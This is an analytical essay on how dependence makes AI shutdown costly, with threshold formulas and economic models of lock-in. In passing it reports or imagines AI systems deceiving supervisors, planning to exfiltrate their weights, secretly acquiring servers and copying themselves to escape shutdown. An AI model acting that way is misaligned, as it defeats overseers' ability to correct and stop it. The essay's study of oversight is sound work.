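# Formal and usable human leverage over AI when shutting it down becomes very costly

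## What is the difference between having a lever over AI and being able to use it?

People own the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, supply their power, and can change the laws that govern them, so in principle people can switch the systems off. Doing so may become very hard once hospitals, banks and public offices rely on a system, even if the switch still works. People could then lose control over AI while keeping every legal and technical means of control. Researchers disagree about how likely that is.

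Suppose that a national regulator may lawfully order a company to stop running one of its AI models. Hospitals use the model to sort incoming patients by urgency, and payment firms use it to screen transfers for fraud. Outside testers report that the model has several times given its supervisors false accounts of its own actions, which the company disputes. When the regulator asks what a shutdown would mean, the hospitals say they no longer have enough nurses who can sort patients without the model, and the payment firms say they would have to freeze transfers or let them through unchecked. The regulator asks for another month of tests, and then for another. It never issues the order, although it still has the legal power to do so and the company's engineers would know how to comply.

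A lever is any action by which people could stop or restrict an AI system. Leverage is formal if the lever exists technically and someone has the legal right to pull it. Leverage is usable if the people who hold the lever could and would pull it in time, given the cost, the evidence and their own incentives. The collateral cost of a shutdown is the harm it does to the people and services that depend on the system. In this example, a high collateral cost and a disputed finding have left the regulator with formal but not usable leverage.

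Usability comes in degrees. The same regulator would presumably act within the hour if the model began visibly sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, so a lever can be usable when danger is obvious but not when it is only probable. The action threshold, which is how probable the danger must be to justify the harm a shutdown would cause, is a separate calculation.

### The levers and who holds them

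| Lever | What it does | Who can pull it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping inference (the running of a trained model to produce answers) | The model's copies stop answering | The developer; any other firm that runs copies, for its own copies only |
| Revoking access | A user loses an account, or a system loses permission to read files or make payments | The developer, the cloud provider, or the organisation that gave the permission |
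| Cutting a data centre's power | Every program in the building stops, AI or otherwise | The operator, the electricity supplier, or a government with emergency powers |
| Withdrawing a product | Sales end and customers have to stop using it | The seller; a regulator or court where the law provides for it |
| Refusing to work with the system | The system loses labour, custom or cooperation that it needs | Employees, unions, professional bodies, customers |

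Several parties often have to act together to use a lever over AI. Steve Newman's late-2023 essay in Second Thoughts, *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, considers GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. To stop it, OpenAI's engineers would have had to turn off the ChatGPT website and several interfaces through which other companies' software called the model, perhaps dozens of systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own copies, so it would have had to agree too. Both companies probably had more copies in internal experiments, and may not have had a full list of them.

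A full shutdown means stopping every copy of a model that its developer controls, whether in training or deployed. By Newman's account, OpenAI could have done this while leaving Microsoft's copies running. Most levers also allow graduated measures short of full shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or suspending some users. Cutting the power is the bluntest lever because it also stops unrelated work in the building.

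People can refuse to cooperate with a system without any official's approval, but refusal gives them leverage only if the system needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists strikes and boycotts among the ways people deliberately steer an economy, and adds that police and soldiers can refuse orders. It cites figures that in the United States, labour receives around 60% of national output and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If an employer could replace strikers with AI, workers would still have the legal right to strike, but the employer would have little reason to settle. Similarly, a consumer boycott would have little effect on a firm that sold mostly to other automated firms.

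States also have a lever over each other's AI systems that they could use but have no legal right to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, describe how rival states could sabotage an AI project that threatened to give one country dominance, using methods from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They judge such sabotage relatively easy. If they are right, this is partly because the collateral harm would fall on another country's people, though the attacker would risk retaliation.

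### What has to hold before a lever works

Using a lever over AI effectively requires six conditions, roughly in this order. The lever must exist, and its holder must know of a reason to use it, have the authority to use it, be able to bear the consequences, be willing to use it, and act in time and with effect. Formal leverage covers only existence and authority. An AI system might also defeat a shutdown, for instance by concealing its behaviour or copying itself to other computers, but human reluctance would remain a problem even if the system never resisted.

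In the regulator's case, each condition can fail even when the ones before it hold. The regulator may have no lever to begin with. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy, and an order to the company would not stop them.

A regulator that has the lever may still see no reason to pull it. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only under other conditions of use, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and people can inspect only a fraction of the decisions that automated systems make. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two mistakes: people may fail to notice how powerful a system has become, or they may know how powerful it is but fail to notice that its effects are harmful. People who make the second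 mistake would leave the system running even while watching it closely.

People can also notice a warning and explain it away. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building superhuman AI, companies have repeatedly caught models planning to steal their own weights. Each time, they dismissed the finding because the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. Some of those dismissals may have been correct, since an artificial test can provoke behaviour that ordinary use would not. The regulator therefore has to judge a report that the company has a plausible reason to doubt.

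The people who recognize a danger may not have the authority to act on it. Newman illustrates this with a short story about a company whose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have secretly rented hundreds of thousands of servers. The engineers recommend shutting the agents down. The board, which has the authority to do so, agrees that the matter is serious, but because thousands of firms depend on the product, it asks the engineers to investigate for another 24 hours. The agents use that time to move out of reach.

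A regulator with knowledge and authority may still be literally unable to bear the collateral damage of a shutdown if hospitals have no fallback (a working substitute, human or technical, that can take over when an AI system stops). The forum post observes that collateral damage obstructs a shutdown in two ways. It makes the shutdown less attractive to whoever decides, and it gives everyone who would lose a livelihood or a convenience a reason to fight the decision. People can therefore unplug the system only if those who depend on it support the decision or lose the argument over it.

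Being able to bear the losses from a shutdown is different from being willing to bear them, and most of Newman's argument concerns willingness. He gives four reasons why nobody would press the button: those in control will not want to, everyone around them will be angry, they will put the decision off, and pressing it may turn out to be complicated. The first two reasons follow from who gains and who loses. Shareholders, employees and customers would each lose something specific, while the benefit, a reduced chance of an unknown disaster, would be spread thinly over everyone on Earth. A successful shutdown would also leave no evidence that it had been needed. If NASA's managers had heeded the warnings about cold weather and delayed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to prove them right, and they would have had to defend an expensive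 delay.

Putting off a difficult decision can end in disaster even when each delay is reasonable. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have meant losing a lot of time and the forecast might improve. By the time the forecast was certain, it was too late to move the rocket. Ray Nagin, the mayor of New Orleans, did not order a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, when, by Newman's figures, more than 70,000 people could no longer get out. Shutdowns can also be complicated. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, when users had taught it to produce offensive messages, and accidentally switched it back on a week later during testing.

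These cases show that people holding a lever can freeze, but they are little evidence of how often this happens. Newman picked them from among the failures, and a launch that managers postponed or a city that a mayor evacuated in time leaves much less of a record, for the reason he gives. His main example was the OpenAI board, which had just dismissed the company's chief executive and then taken him back. A reader commented on the essay that Newman had it backwards. The reader argued that the dismissal held until people concluded that the board had no real reason for it, so a switch would work for anyone who did have a reason.

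Sienicki and Sienicki express a comparable list mathematically, writing the capacity to intervene, $C_{\text{int}}$, as a function of six terms. Four are people's ability to locate the dangerous process, observe its behaviour, call on effective authority and isolate the relevant parts. The other two are how far important functions depend on the system and what independent fallback is available. The paper doesn't specify the function's form or the terms' units, so the function serves as a checklist. The dependence and fallback terms cover how much harm a shutdown would do. No term covers willingness to intervene, unless "effective" authority is taken to include it, and two regulators with identical scores on all six terms could still decide differently.

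### How the argument developed

In the BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they did. He accepted that people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but was troubled by the humiliation that would remain. He did not consider what people might lose by turning off the power. Hardly anyone depended on a computer in 1951, and it seemed possible to switch one off without losing anything.

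Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with his bombs, described how people could become too dependent on machines to turn them off. His manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which *The Washington Post* printed in September 1995, supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Kaczynski expected people to let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, rather than hand over power voluntarily or have the machines seize it. Eventually, the decisions that kept the system running would be too complex for people to make. People would then depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

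Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted the passage in *Wired*. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski as the writer only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called his acts murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw merit in this reasoning. He also took the book to the computer designer Danny Hillis and asked about its forecast that humans would merge with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, and he seems to have been at peace with that. In Kaczynski's argument, people become dependent on machines by getting used to such changes.

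Kaczynski's passage considers only a choice between keeping all the machines and turning them all off, which makes it weaker than it first appears. Later writers have broken the problem into parts. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six relevant properties of AI systems: rapid growth, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansion. Any one of them, if strong enough, can make a system hard to unplug. The post predicts that dependence will cause trouble first, and that emotional attachment to AI companions may matter as much as money.

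Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such dependence could build up without anyone choosing it. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to firms that accept it. Once AI-run operations set the pace, the remaining firms need more AI just to keep up, and their staff lose the skills to take over again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. They extend the argument to armies, since a state that gave up military AI on its own would face better-armed rivals. This is a projection, and they do not measure how far the process has gone. The grid comparison also suggests that a partial shutdown could be possible, since grid operators who run short of supply cut off districts in turn, painful as that is.

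Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, as well as that people will come to depend on AI. They argue that governments and markets have served people tolerably well largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI met the needs of governments and markets instead, elections and oversight boards could continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. The argument depends on AI replacing almost all human work. By their own figures, labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the aggregate numbers they cite show no such shift yet.

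Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) give the plainest statement of the gap between formal and usable leverage. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access while its effective control weakens, because without a workable alternative it finds intervening harder and harder. They also grant that switching off a model on known infrastructure is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings.

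### Why usable leverage could end first

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Much of the writing about misaligned AI concerns takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the resources and institutions people would need to overrule them, perhaps after a period of deception. A takeover would end formal and usable leverage at roughly the same time. When people grow dependent on AI, they can lose usable leverage years before they lose formal leverage.

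Formal and usable leverage change in different ways. Formal leverage ends through an identifiable act, such as a parliament repealing a statute or a company giving up its control of the servers. Usable leverage erodes through purchases and staffing decisions that have nothing to do with shutdown. When a hospital lets its last experienced triage nurses retire, for example, it becomes harder for the regulator to justify a shutdown, possibly without either of them noticing. Each such decision increases the collateral harm a shutdown would cause, and so the strength of evidence a sensible regulator would demand before ordering one. Formal leverage can also disappear first, since a legislature could abolish the regulator's power while the model was still new and nobody would miss it.

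Losing the use of a lever is different from passing the point of no return, the time after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, whether or not anyone notices. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a closely related distinction between $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, how much real influence people have at time $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $Q_{\text{agency}}$, the probability that people avoid losing that influence permanently, given that some hazardous process is under way. The first can be low while the second is high, so long as people keep the skills and institutions to reverse course. They therefore ask anyone who claims the loss is permanent to explain what rules out recovery, and they do not accept a long period of dependence as proof.

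Whether losing a lever matters depends on whether it can be recovered in time. Suppose the hospitals need two years to retrain their nurses to work without the model, and the model will do irreparable damage within one. If the hospitals cannot stop using it suddenly, because patients would die and the government would fall before the shutdown was complete, the point of no return has already passed. If the regulator could order the shutdown but is unwilling to, that point has not been reached, and better evidence or a bolder official could quickly make the lever usable again. An outside observer can't tell these situations apart until someone tries to shut the model down.

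## How strong must the evidence be before a costly shutdown is worth it?

The regulator who kept asking for another month of tests had to decide how sure to be before ordering a shutdown. That depends on how much harm the shutdown would do, how much it would prevent, and whether it would work. Waiting for certainty is a poor policy because the first conclusive sign of danger may be the disaster itself. But if patients will die because of the shutdown, a bare suspicion is not enough to justify it.

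### The action threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a system is dangerous, in the sense that it will cause a loss $L$ if it runs on. Shutting it down costs $C$, the collateral cost, whether or not the system was dangerous. The shutdown works with probability $e$. If people leave the system running, the expected loss is $pL$. If they shut it down, they pay $C$, and they still suffer the loss if the system was dangerous and the shutdown failed, so the expected loss is $C + p(1-e)L$. Shutting down is the better choice when

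$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold. $C$ and $L$ can be measured in money, lives or anything else, as long as they share a unit.

Suppose $L = 100$ and the shutdown is sure to work ($e = 1$). If the hospitals adopted the model last month and still have their old procedures, $C$ might be 3, and the regulator should act once the danger is more than 3% likely. If they have come to rely on it, $C$ might be 20, and the threshold is 20%. If the shutdown has only an even chance of working ($e = 0.5$), perhaps because other firms run copies, the thresholds double to 6% and 40%.

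A less reliable shutdown needs more evidence because, when $e$ is low, the regulator would cause the full collateral damage for half the protection. There is reason to hurry only if $e$ is falling, since a later attempt would be less likely to work.

### How much evidence that takes

Suppose that before any tests the regulator thought the model had a 1% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. A probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, and a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, so the evidence must supply a ratio of

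$$\frac{3/97}{1/99} \approx 3.1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{20/80}{1/99} \approx 24.8.$$

A test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 when it flags a model. A test that flags 75% of dangerous models would have to flag no more than 3% of safe ones to reach 25 to 1.

The dispute between the testers and the company is about this ratio. If a safe model would also have given its supervisors false accounts under such artificial conditions, the finding is barely evidence of danger. People can also read real incidents both ways, such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Weak findings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Three findings of 3 to 1 combine to 27 to 1, which raises a 1% probability of danger to 21%. But three runs of the same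 test share its flaws and count for little more than one, so the regulator's extra months would help only if they were used for different kinds of tests.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a similar rule for releasing a model, based on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay release unnecessarily. If it is 100 times worse, and the model is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the tests have to favour safety by 100 to 1. If an unsafe model would fail about one test in a hundred, the model must pass 915 tests without a failure. If an unsafe model would fail only one in ten thousand, it must pass 92,097, which the paper considers out of reach of existing practice.

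The ratio changes once people depend on the model. With $L = 100$ and $C = 20$, leaving a dangerous system on wastes 80, which is the loss minus what the shutdown would have cost. Stopping a safe one wastes 20, so the ratio is 4 to 1, and a shutdown is justified only if the chance of danger is above 20%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would be far too risky to release under the 100 to 1 rule, but if it were already in use in the hospitals, the regulator should leave it running.

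### Society's threshold and the official's

So far we have assumed that the person deciding counts every loss in full, but an official may not. The official would be directly responsible for the collateral cost of a shutdown they ordered, but would share the blame for a catastrophe with the developer, the testers and their own predecessors. Much of the damage from a catastrophe might also fall on other countries. Suppose the official counts only 25 of the 100 lost in a catastrophe, but all of the shutdown's collateral cost $C$.

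| Collateral cost | Chance the shutdown works | Society's threshold | Evidence needed, from 1% | Official's threshold | Evidence needed, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3% | 3 to 1 | 12% | 14 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6% | 6 to 1 | 24% | 31 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 20% | 25 to 1 | 80% | 396 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40% | 66 to 1 | 160% | No evidence suffices |

In the last row, the official would refuse to act even if certain of the danger, because an order would spare them an expected loss of 12.5 but impose a loss of 20. In the row above, society would want a shutdown at any probability over 20%, but the official only at one over 80%. Between those probabilities, the official would ask for more evidence, perhaps sincerely.

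The gap arises because the official feels unequal shares of the collateral cost and the loss. An official who felt a quarter of each would have the same threshold as society. An official whom the public blamed for every accident, but never for lost services, would instead stop systems too readily. Newman's point that a shutdown hurts specific people but benefits everyone suggests that officials more often feel too much of the collateral cost relative to the loss, though it is hard to say how much more often. The 25 is only an illustration.

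### Does the risk of extinction mean always stopping?

If a misaligned AI could kill everyone, a loss of 100 looks far too small. As $L$ grows, the threshold falls towards zero, which seems to imply that people should stop any system with any chance of causing extinction. With $L = 10{,}000$ and $C = 20$, the threshold is 0.2%, so a regulator who started from a probability of 1% should stop the system without running any tests.

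Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge with a family on board. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and any sane passenger would refuse. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones makes a related argument about money. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP at the height of the Covid pandemic to slow a disease that killed around 0.3% of those it infected, and concludes that even a 1% risk from AI would justify economically large action. If willingness to pay grew in proportion to the risk of death, avoiding a 1% chance that everyone dies would be worth about 13% of a year's GDP. Jones does not claim that the Covid spending was the right amount.

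One reply is that a near-zero threshold produces repeated false alarms. If a regulator reviews ten safe systems a year with a test that wrongly flags 5% of them, the chance of at least one false alarm each year is about 40%. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, considers what happens if a regulator or insurer dramatically overestimates how likely or severe a catastrophe is, but does not judge whether today's pessimists do so. In the formula, overestimating $L$ tenfold cuts the threshold from 20% to 2%, and evidence of 2 to 1 is then enough to close a system that hospitals need. The reply is weaker if the loss really is enormous. Ten false alarms at 20 each total 200, which is twice a loss of 100 but a fiftieth of a loss of 10,000. False alarms matter more if they teach users to evade shutdown orders or lead legislators to abolish the power to issue them,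 because that would lower $e$ when an alarm is real.

If $L$ is infinite, any extinction scenario with a probability above zero justifies a shutdown, however far-fetched. But in other far-fetched scenarios the shutdown itself causes extinction, for instance because the system would have spotted a new pandemic or because a more reckless rival takes the lead. With infinite losses on both sides, the formula gives no answer. If $L$ is finite but huge, the answer depends on whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion, and no test can tell those apart for an event that has never happened.

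An extinction-sized loss should be weighted by the probability of extinction, which is smaller than the probability that a system misbehaves, because people must also be unable to stop the system before the worst happens. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing arguments that people would be unable to stop it need substantial additional assumptions and evidence to support fears of extinction. If he is right, a 20% chance that a model is misaligned might mean only a tiny chance of extinction.

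A rule of always stopping would in effect give the decision to anyone who could describe a terrible enough outcome, and patients would lose care because of an estimate that nobody could check. But an official who has to answer for the cost of a shutdown might not respond at all to the size of the loss from not stopping. Someone who feels 25 when that loss is 100 may still feel about 25 when it is 10,000, since a ruined career cannot be ruined further. The argument from extinction can therefore bring society's threshold for stopping close to zero while the official's stays at 80%.

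Häggström's example works because five minutes is trivial to give up. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, taking a 1% risk would no longer be obviously reckless. The extinction argument is therefore strongest when little is lost by stopping, such as before a model's release, when weak evidence is enough to justify a delay, and weakest when stopping would itself kill people.

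### Waiting for better evidence

The formula compares stopping now with never stopping, but the regulator can also wait, learn more, and then decide. Suppose the danger is 30% likely, with $L = 100$, $C = 20$ and $e = 1$. Stopping now costs 20, and running the system indefinitely costs an expected 30. Now suppose that a year of study would settle whether the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing the loss during that year. Waiting then costs

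$$0.3 \times (0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 20) = 8.4,$$

which is much less than stopping now, even though 30% is well above the threshold. Information has this value because there is a 70% chance that the study will spare everyone a pointless shutdown.

Waiting leaves people exposed to danger. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a 1% chance of catastrophe each month adds up to about 11% over a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed 1% a month per company as a possible cap on the risk that leading AI developers may impose. Each monthly extension at that level would look small, but twelve of them would add up to an expected loss of more than a tenth of $L$.

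The calculation for waiting also depends on a shutdown costing the same next year as it does today. $C$ may rise if people build other services on the model and staff forget the old procedures. Suppose it rises from 20 to 60 during the year of study. Waiting then costs $0.3 \times (0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 60) = 19.2$, which is hardly better than the 20 it costs to stop at once, even if the study gives a perfect answer.

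Waiting a year for an ordinary study would leave the regulator worse off. Suppose the year's findings are three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, which raises the probability of danger from 30% to 56%. Over the same year, the threshold for a shutdown rises from 20% to 60%. A shutdown was justified a year ago and no longer is, even though the evidence of danger is now stronger. Waiting could have seemed prudent at every monthly meeting because the regulator was comparing the value of more information with the current cost of a shutdown and ignoring how much that cost would grow.

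### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this trap in technology generally in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but too much else depended on cars for change to be easy.

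In the formula, $p$ and $C$ both rise as a technology spreads. Suppose reports of harm raise $p$ from 1% to 15% to 50% over a decade, while growing dependence raises the threshold from 3% to 20% to 60%. The evidence gets stronger, but it doesn't justify a shutdown at any of these points.

But Collingridge would not have accepted the formula. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge thought people choosing how to develop a new technology don't know its possible outcomes, so they have no probabilities to multiply. He rejected attempts to solve the dilemma with Bayesian decision theory and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. Genus and Stirling list other remedies from his book, such as keeping several technical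 options open, managing how entrenched a technology becomes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For example, a hospital system could follow his advice by buying triage software from four suppliers.

Croy objects that Collingridge's approach also requires prediction. Making decisions correctable costs money, and people can only judge whether it is worth paying if they have some idea how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If they knew nothing, they would have no reason to prefer a flexible design. Croy thinks people have partial knowledge of most technologies and can make predictions of varying reliability.

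The threshold can be useful even when predictions are rough. If one expert puts the danger at 5% and another at 15%, both favour a shutdown when $C$ is 3 and both oppose it when $C$ is 20. Their disagreement only matters if the threshold falls between their estimates. An uncertain $p$ is therefore a smaller problem while the cost of stopping is very low.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge, and who has the power to act. The timing assumption may not hold for AI, because developers can test a model before anyone depends on it. Economists have studied how much this early testing helps.

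### What models of risky adoption imply about going back

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. Society learns about this simply by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If the disaster comes, each sector using the new technology has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage it suffers is proportional to how capable the technology has become. A sector should adopt the technology when

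$$\text{gain from using it now} > \mu \lambda \eta \times \text{loss to a sector that cannot switch back},$$

where $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance of getting stuck. If $\eta$ were zero, the right-hand side would vanish, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive, however likely the disaster. In this model the whole case for caution comes from the difficulty of going back.

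Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a 20% chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before it strikes, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. They assume half the sectors could not switch back. The best path to full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly in this example because the damage grows with its capabilities. They stress that the real values are hugely uncertain.

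In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, which is also why the official's threshold is too high. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology, at a higher rate in sectors that are more likely to get stuck. Where governments cannot tailor the tax to each sector, they can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record.

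The model makes reversal easier than it would be for the regulator. It assumes that sectors able to switch back do so immediately and at no cost, and that the chance of getting stuck does not rise with years of use. If that chance did rise, slow adoption would presumably look even better. The model also assumes that the disaster does no lasting harm to a sector that switches back in time, so it does not cover a disaster that kills people immediately.

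Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes how people learn. In his two-period model, harm comes to light only if people use the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period if it is safe, that it does damage of 5 on top of that benefit if it is not, and that the next period counts for 0.9 of this one. Without any learning, people should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If they can learn by using it and then stop, they should adopt it fully at any probability up to about 32%, because the first period works as an experiment. (This figure follows from the model's payoffs. The condition printed in the January 2024 draft has a minus sign where the payoffs require a plus.)

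If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is right only below about 12%. Above that, optimists about AI should adopt it more slowly than they otherwise would, while moderate pessimists should still adopt a little of it in order to learn. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, nobody needs to adopt AI to find out, and irreversibility gives optimists a reason to delay. Gans's result depends on people being able to stop after the experiment. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate essay, draws the practical conclusion that small-scale experiments are better than a pause, as long as the damage can still be limited.

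Neither model includes the regulator's main difficulty, which is deciding whether to believe a disputed finding. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is unmistakable when it happens, and Gans assumes that a signal of harm is always correct, so neither model has false alarms.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. A firm decides how far to scale it up and may not bear all the harm it does to others. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. They also prove that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon for a better one later. In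 their model, the technology's scale can never fall, so the strongest action available is to freeze it. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), makes the same assumption about research, on the grounds that people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. Use, unlike knowledge, can be reversed, since a hospital can stop using a model that its developer still knows how to build. A cap could still help with the waiting problem. A regulator who wants another year of tests could bar new users in the meantime, which would stop one source of the rise in $C$, though existing users could still grow more dependent.

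Gan (2026) models a pause in which a developer uses its computing power for safety research. How much the pause achieves depends on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured. In his main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. One policy that puts safety research first reduces this to 8%, even if the research is much less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, so on these figures the policy is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least as bad as losing about a fifth of that value. But customers would receive nothing for the first two years. Gan counts this as lost services and assumes that the same customers will be there when the service resumes. This leaves out further harm to customers such as hospitals that depend on AI to triage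 patients, which would lose much more than the price of a subscription.

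## Why does AI become harder to remove the longer it is used?

The regulator who waited a year for better evidence ended up worse off because the cost of a shutdown rose from 20 to 60 that year. This cost rises when a system improves, because people lose more by stopping it. It can also rise without any improvement, because the staff, records and suppliers that could take over from the system disappear.

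### What a year without AI costs

Suppose a firm uses AI to process its orders, which saves it 10 a year compared with doing the work by hand. The saving never changes. If the AI stops, the firm loses the saving and also has to restore the old way of working. In the first year, restoring it costs 5, because the clerks who used to process orders still work elsewhere in the firm and their manual is up to date. By the fifth year it costs 40. The clerks have left, the manual describes forms that no longer exist, and the suppliers have closed the phone lines that took orders. A one-year stop therefore costs

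$$5 + 10 = 15 \text{ in year one, but } 40 + 10 = 50 \text{ in year five},$$

although the AI is no more useful than it was. If these were the costs to society as a whole, and a shutdown were sure to prevent a loss of 100, the action threshold would have risen from 15% to 50%.

More generally, if the AI saves $b$ a year and restoring the old way costs $R$, a stop lasting $T$ years costs $R + bT$. The firm's accounts show $b$ every year, but $R$ appears only when somebody tries to stop using the AI. Measuring the firm's dependence by the AI's annual savings would therefore show no change over the five years.

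The firm could have kept $R$ low, but it had little reason to. Suppose it could have held the restoration cost at 5 by spending 3 a year to keep a few clerks in practice. This would save it 35 if the AI stopped in year five. If the firm thinks a stop that year is 5% likely, the expected saving is only 1.75, less than the 3 it would spend that year, so letting the clerks go is cheaper. The firm does not count the effect of a higher $R$ on the regulator's action threshold.

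### Why buyers stay with what they have

Economists have mostly studied the narrower question of why customers stay with one seller when another has a better offer. A switching cost is the one-off cost of replacing a system with another, or with the older way of working. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives everyday examples. Closing a bank account and opening another takes time and effort. People who change software have to learn the new package. Frequent flyers who change airlines lose their progress towards a free trip. In each case the customer has made an investment that is only good with one seller and would have to repeat it with the next.

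Sellers can charge high prices to customers who would find it expensive to leave, so they compete hard to win customers in the first place, for example with introductory offers. In the simplest economic models, the early discounts exactly make up for the high prices that follow. Klemperer thinks the outcome is usually worse, partly because sellers spend money on making it harder to leave. Gillette, for instance, repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit. If AI developers price their products in the same way, AI will be cheapest in its early years, when people know least about its harms. Even if discounts fully compensate customers such as hospitals for becoming dependent on a model, nobody compensates the other people whom a delayed shutdown would endanger.

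Customers can also be stuck because of what other customers do. Some products, such as telephones, become more valuable as more people use them, which is called a network effect. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes switching costs, which give a seller power over its existing buyers, from network effects, which extend that power to other buyers. Klemperer credits Brian Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies with the finding that when people adopt one after another, the market is unstable at first and locked in later.

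Suppose buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half get 5 more units of value from A, the other half get 5 more from B, and each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next buyer. While A and B have similar numbers of users, all buyers choose the one they like better. If A gets more than 50 users ahead by chance, its extra users are worth more than 5, so even people who prefer B choose A. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. Once the lead reaches 200 users, B would have to improve by more than 15 to win back even the buyers who originally preferred it.

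Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a system in use although its users would not choose it afresh. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it although a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, was much better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis contested the details in their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys*. If Dvorak is not much better, typists might well choose QWERTY again, and its survival is weak evidence of lock-in. Klemperer replies that in the 1800s there was clearly a chance that someone would later develop a better keyboard, and it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. He thinks the wider doubt about whether network effects matter much is probably a minority view.

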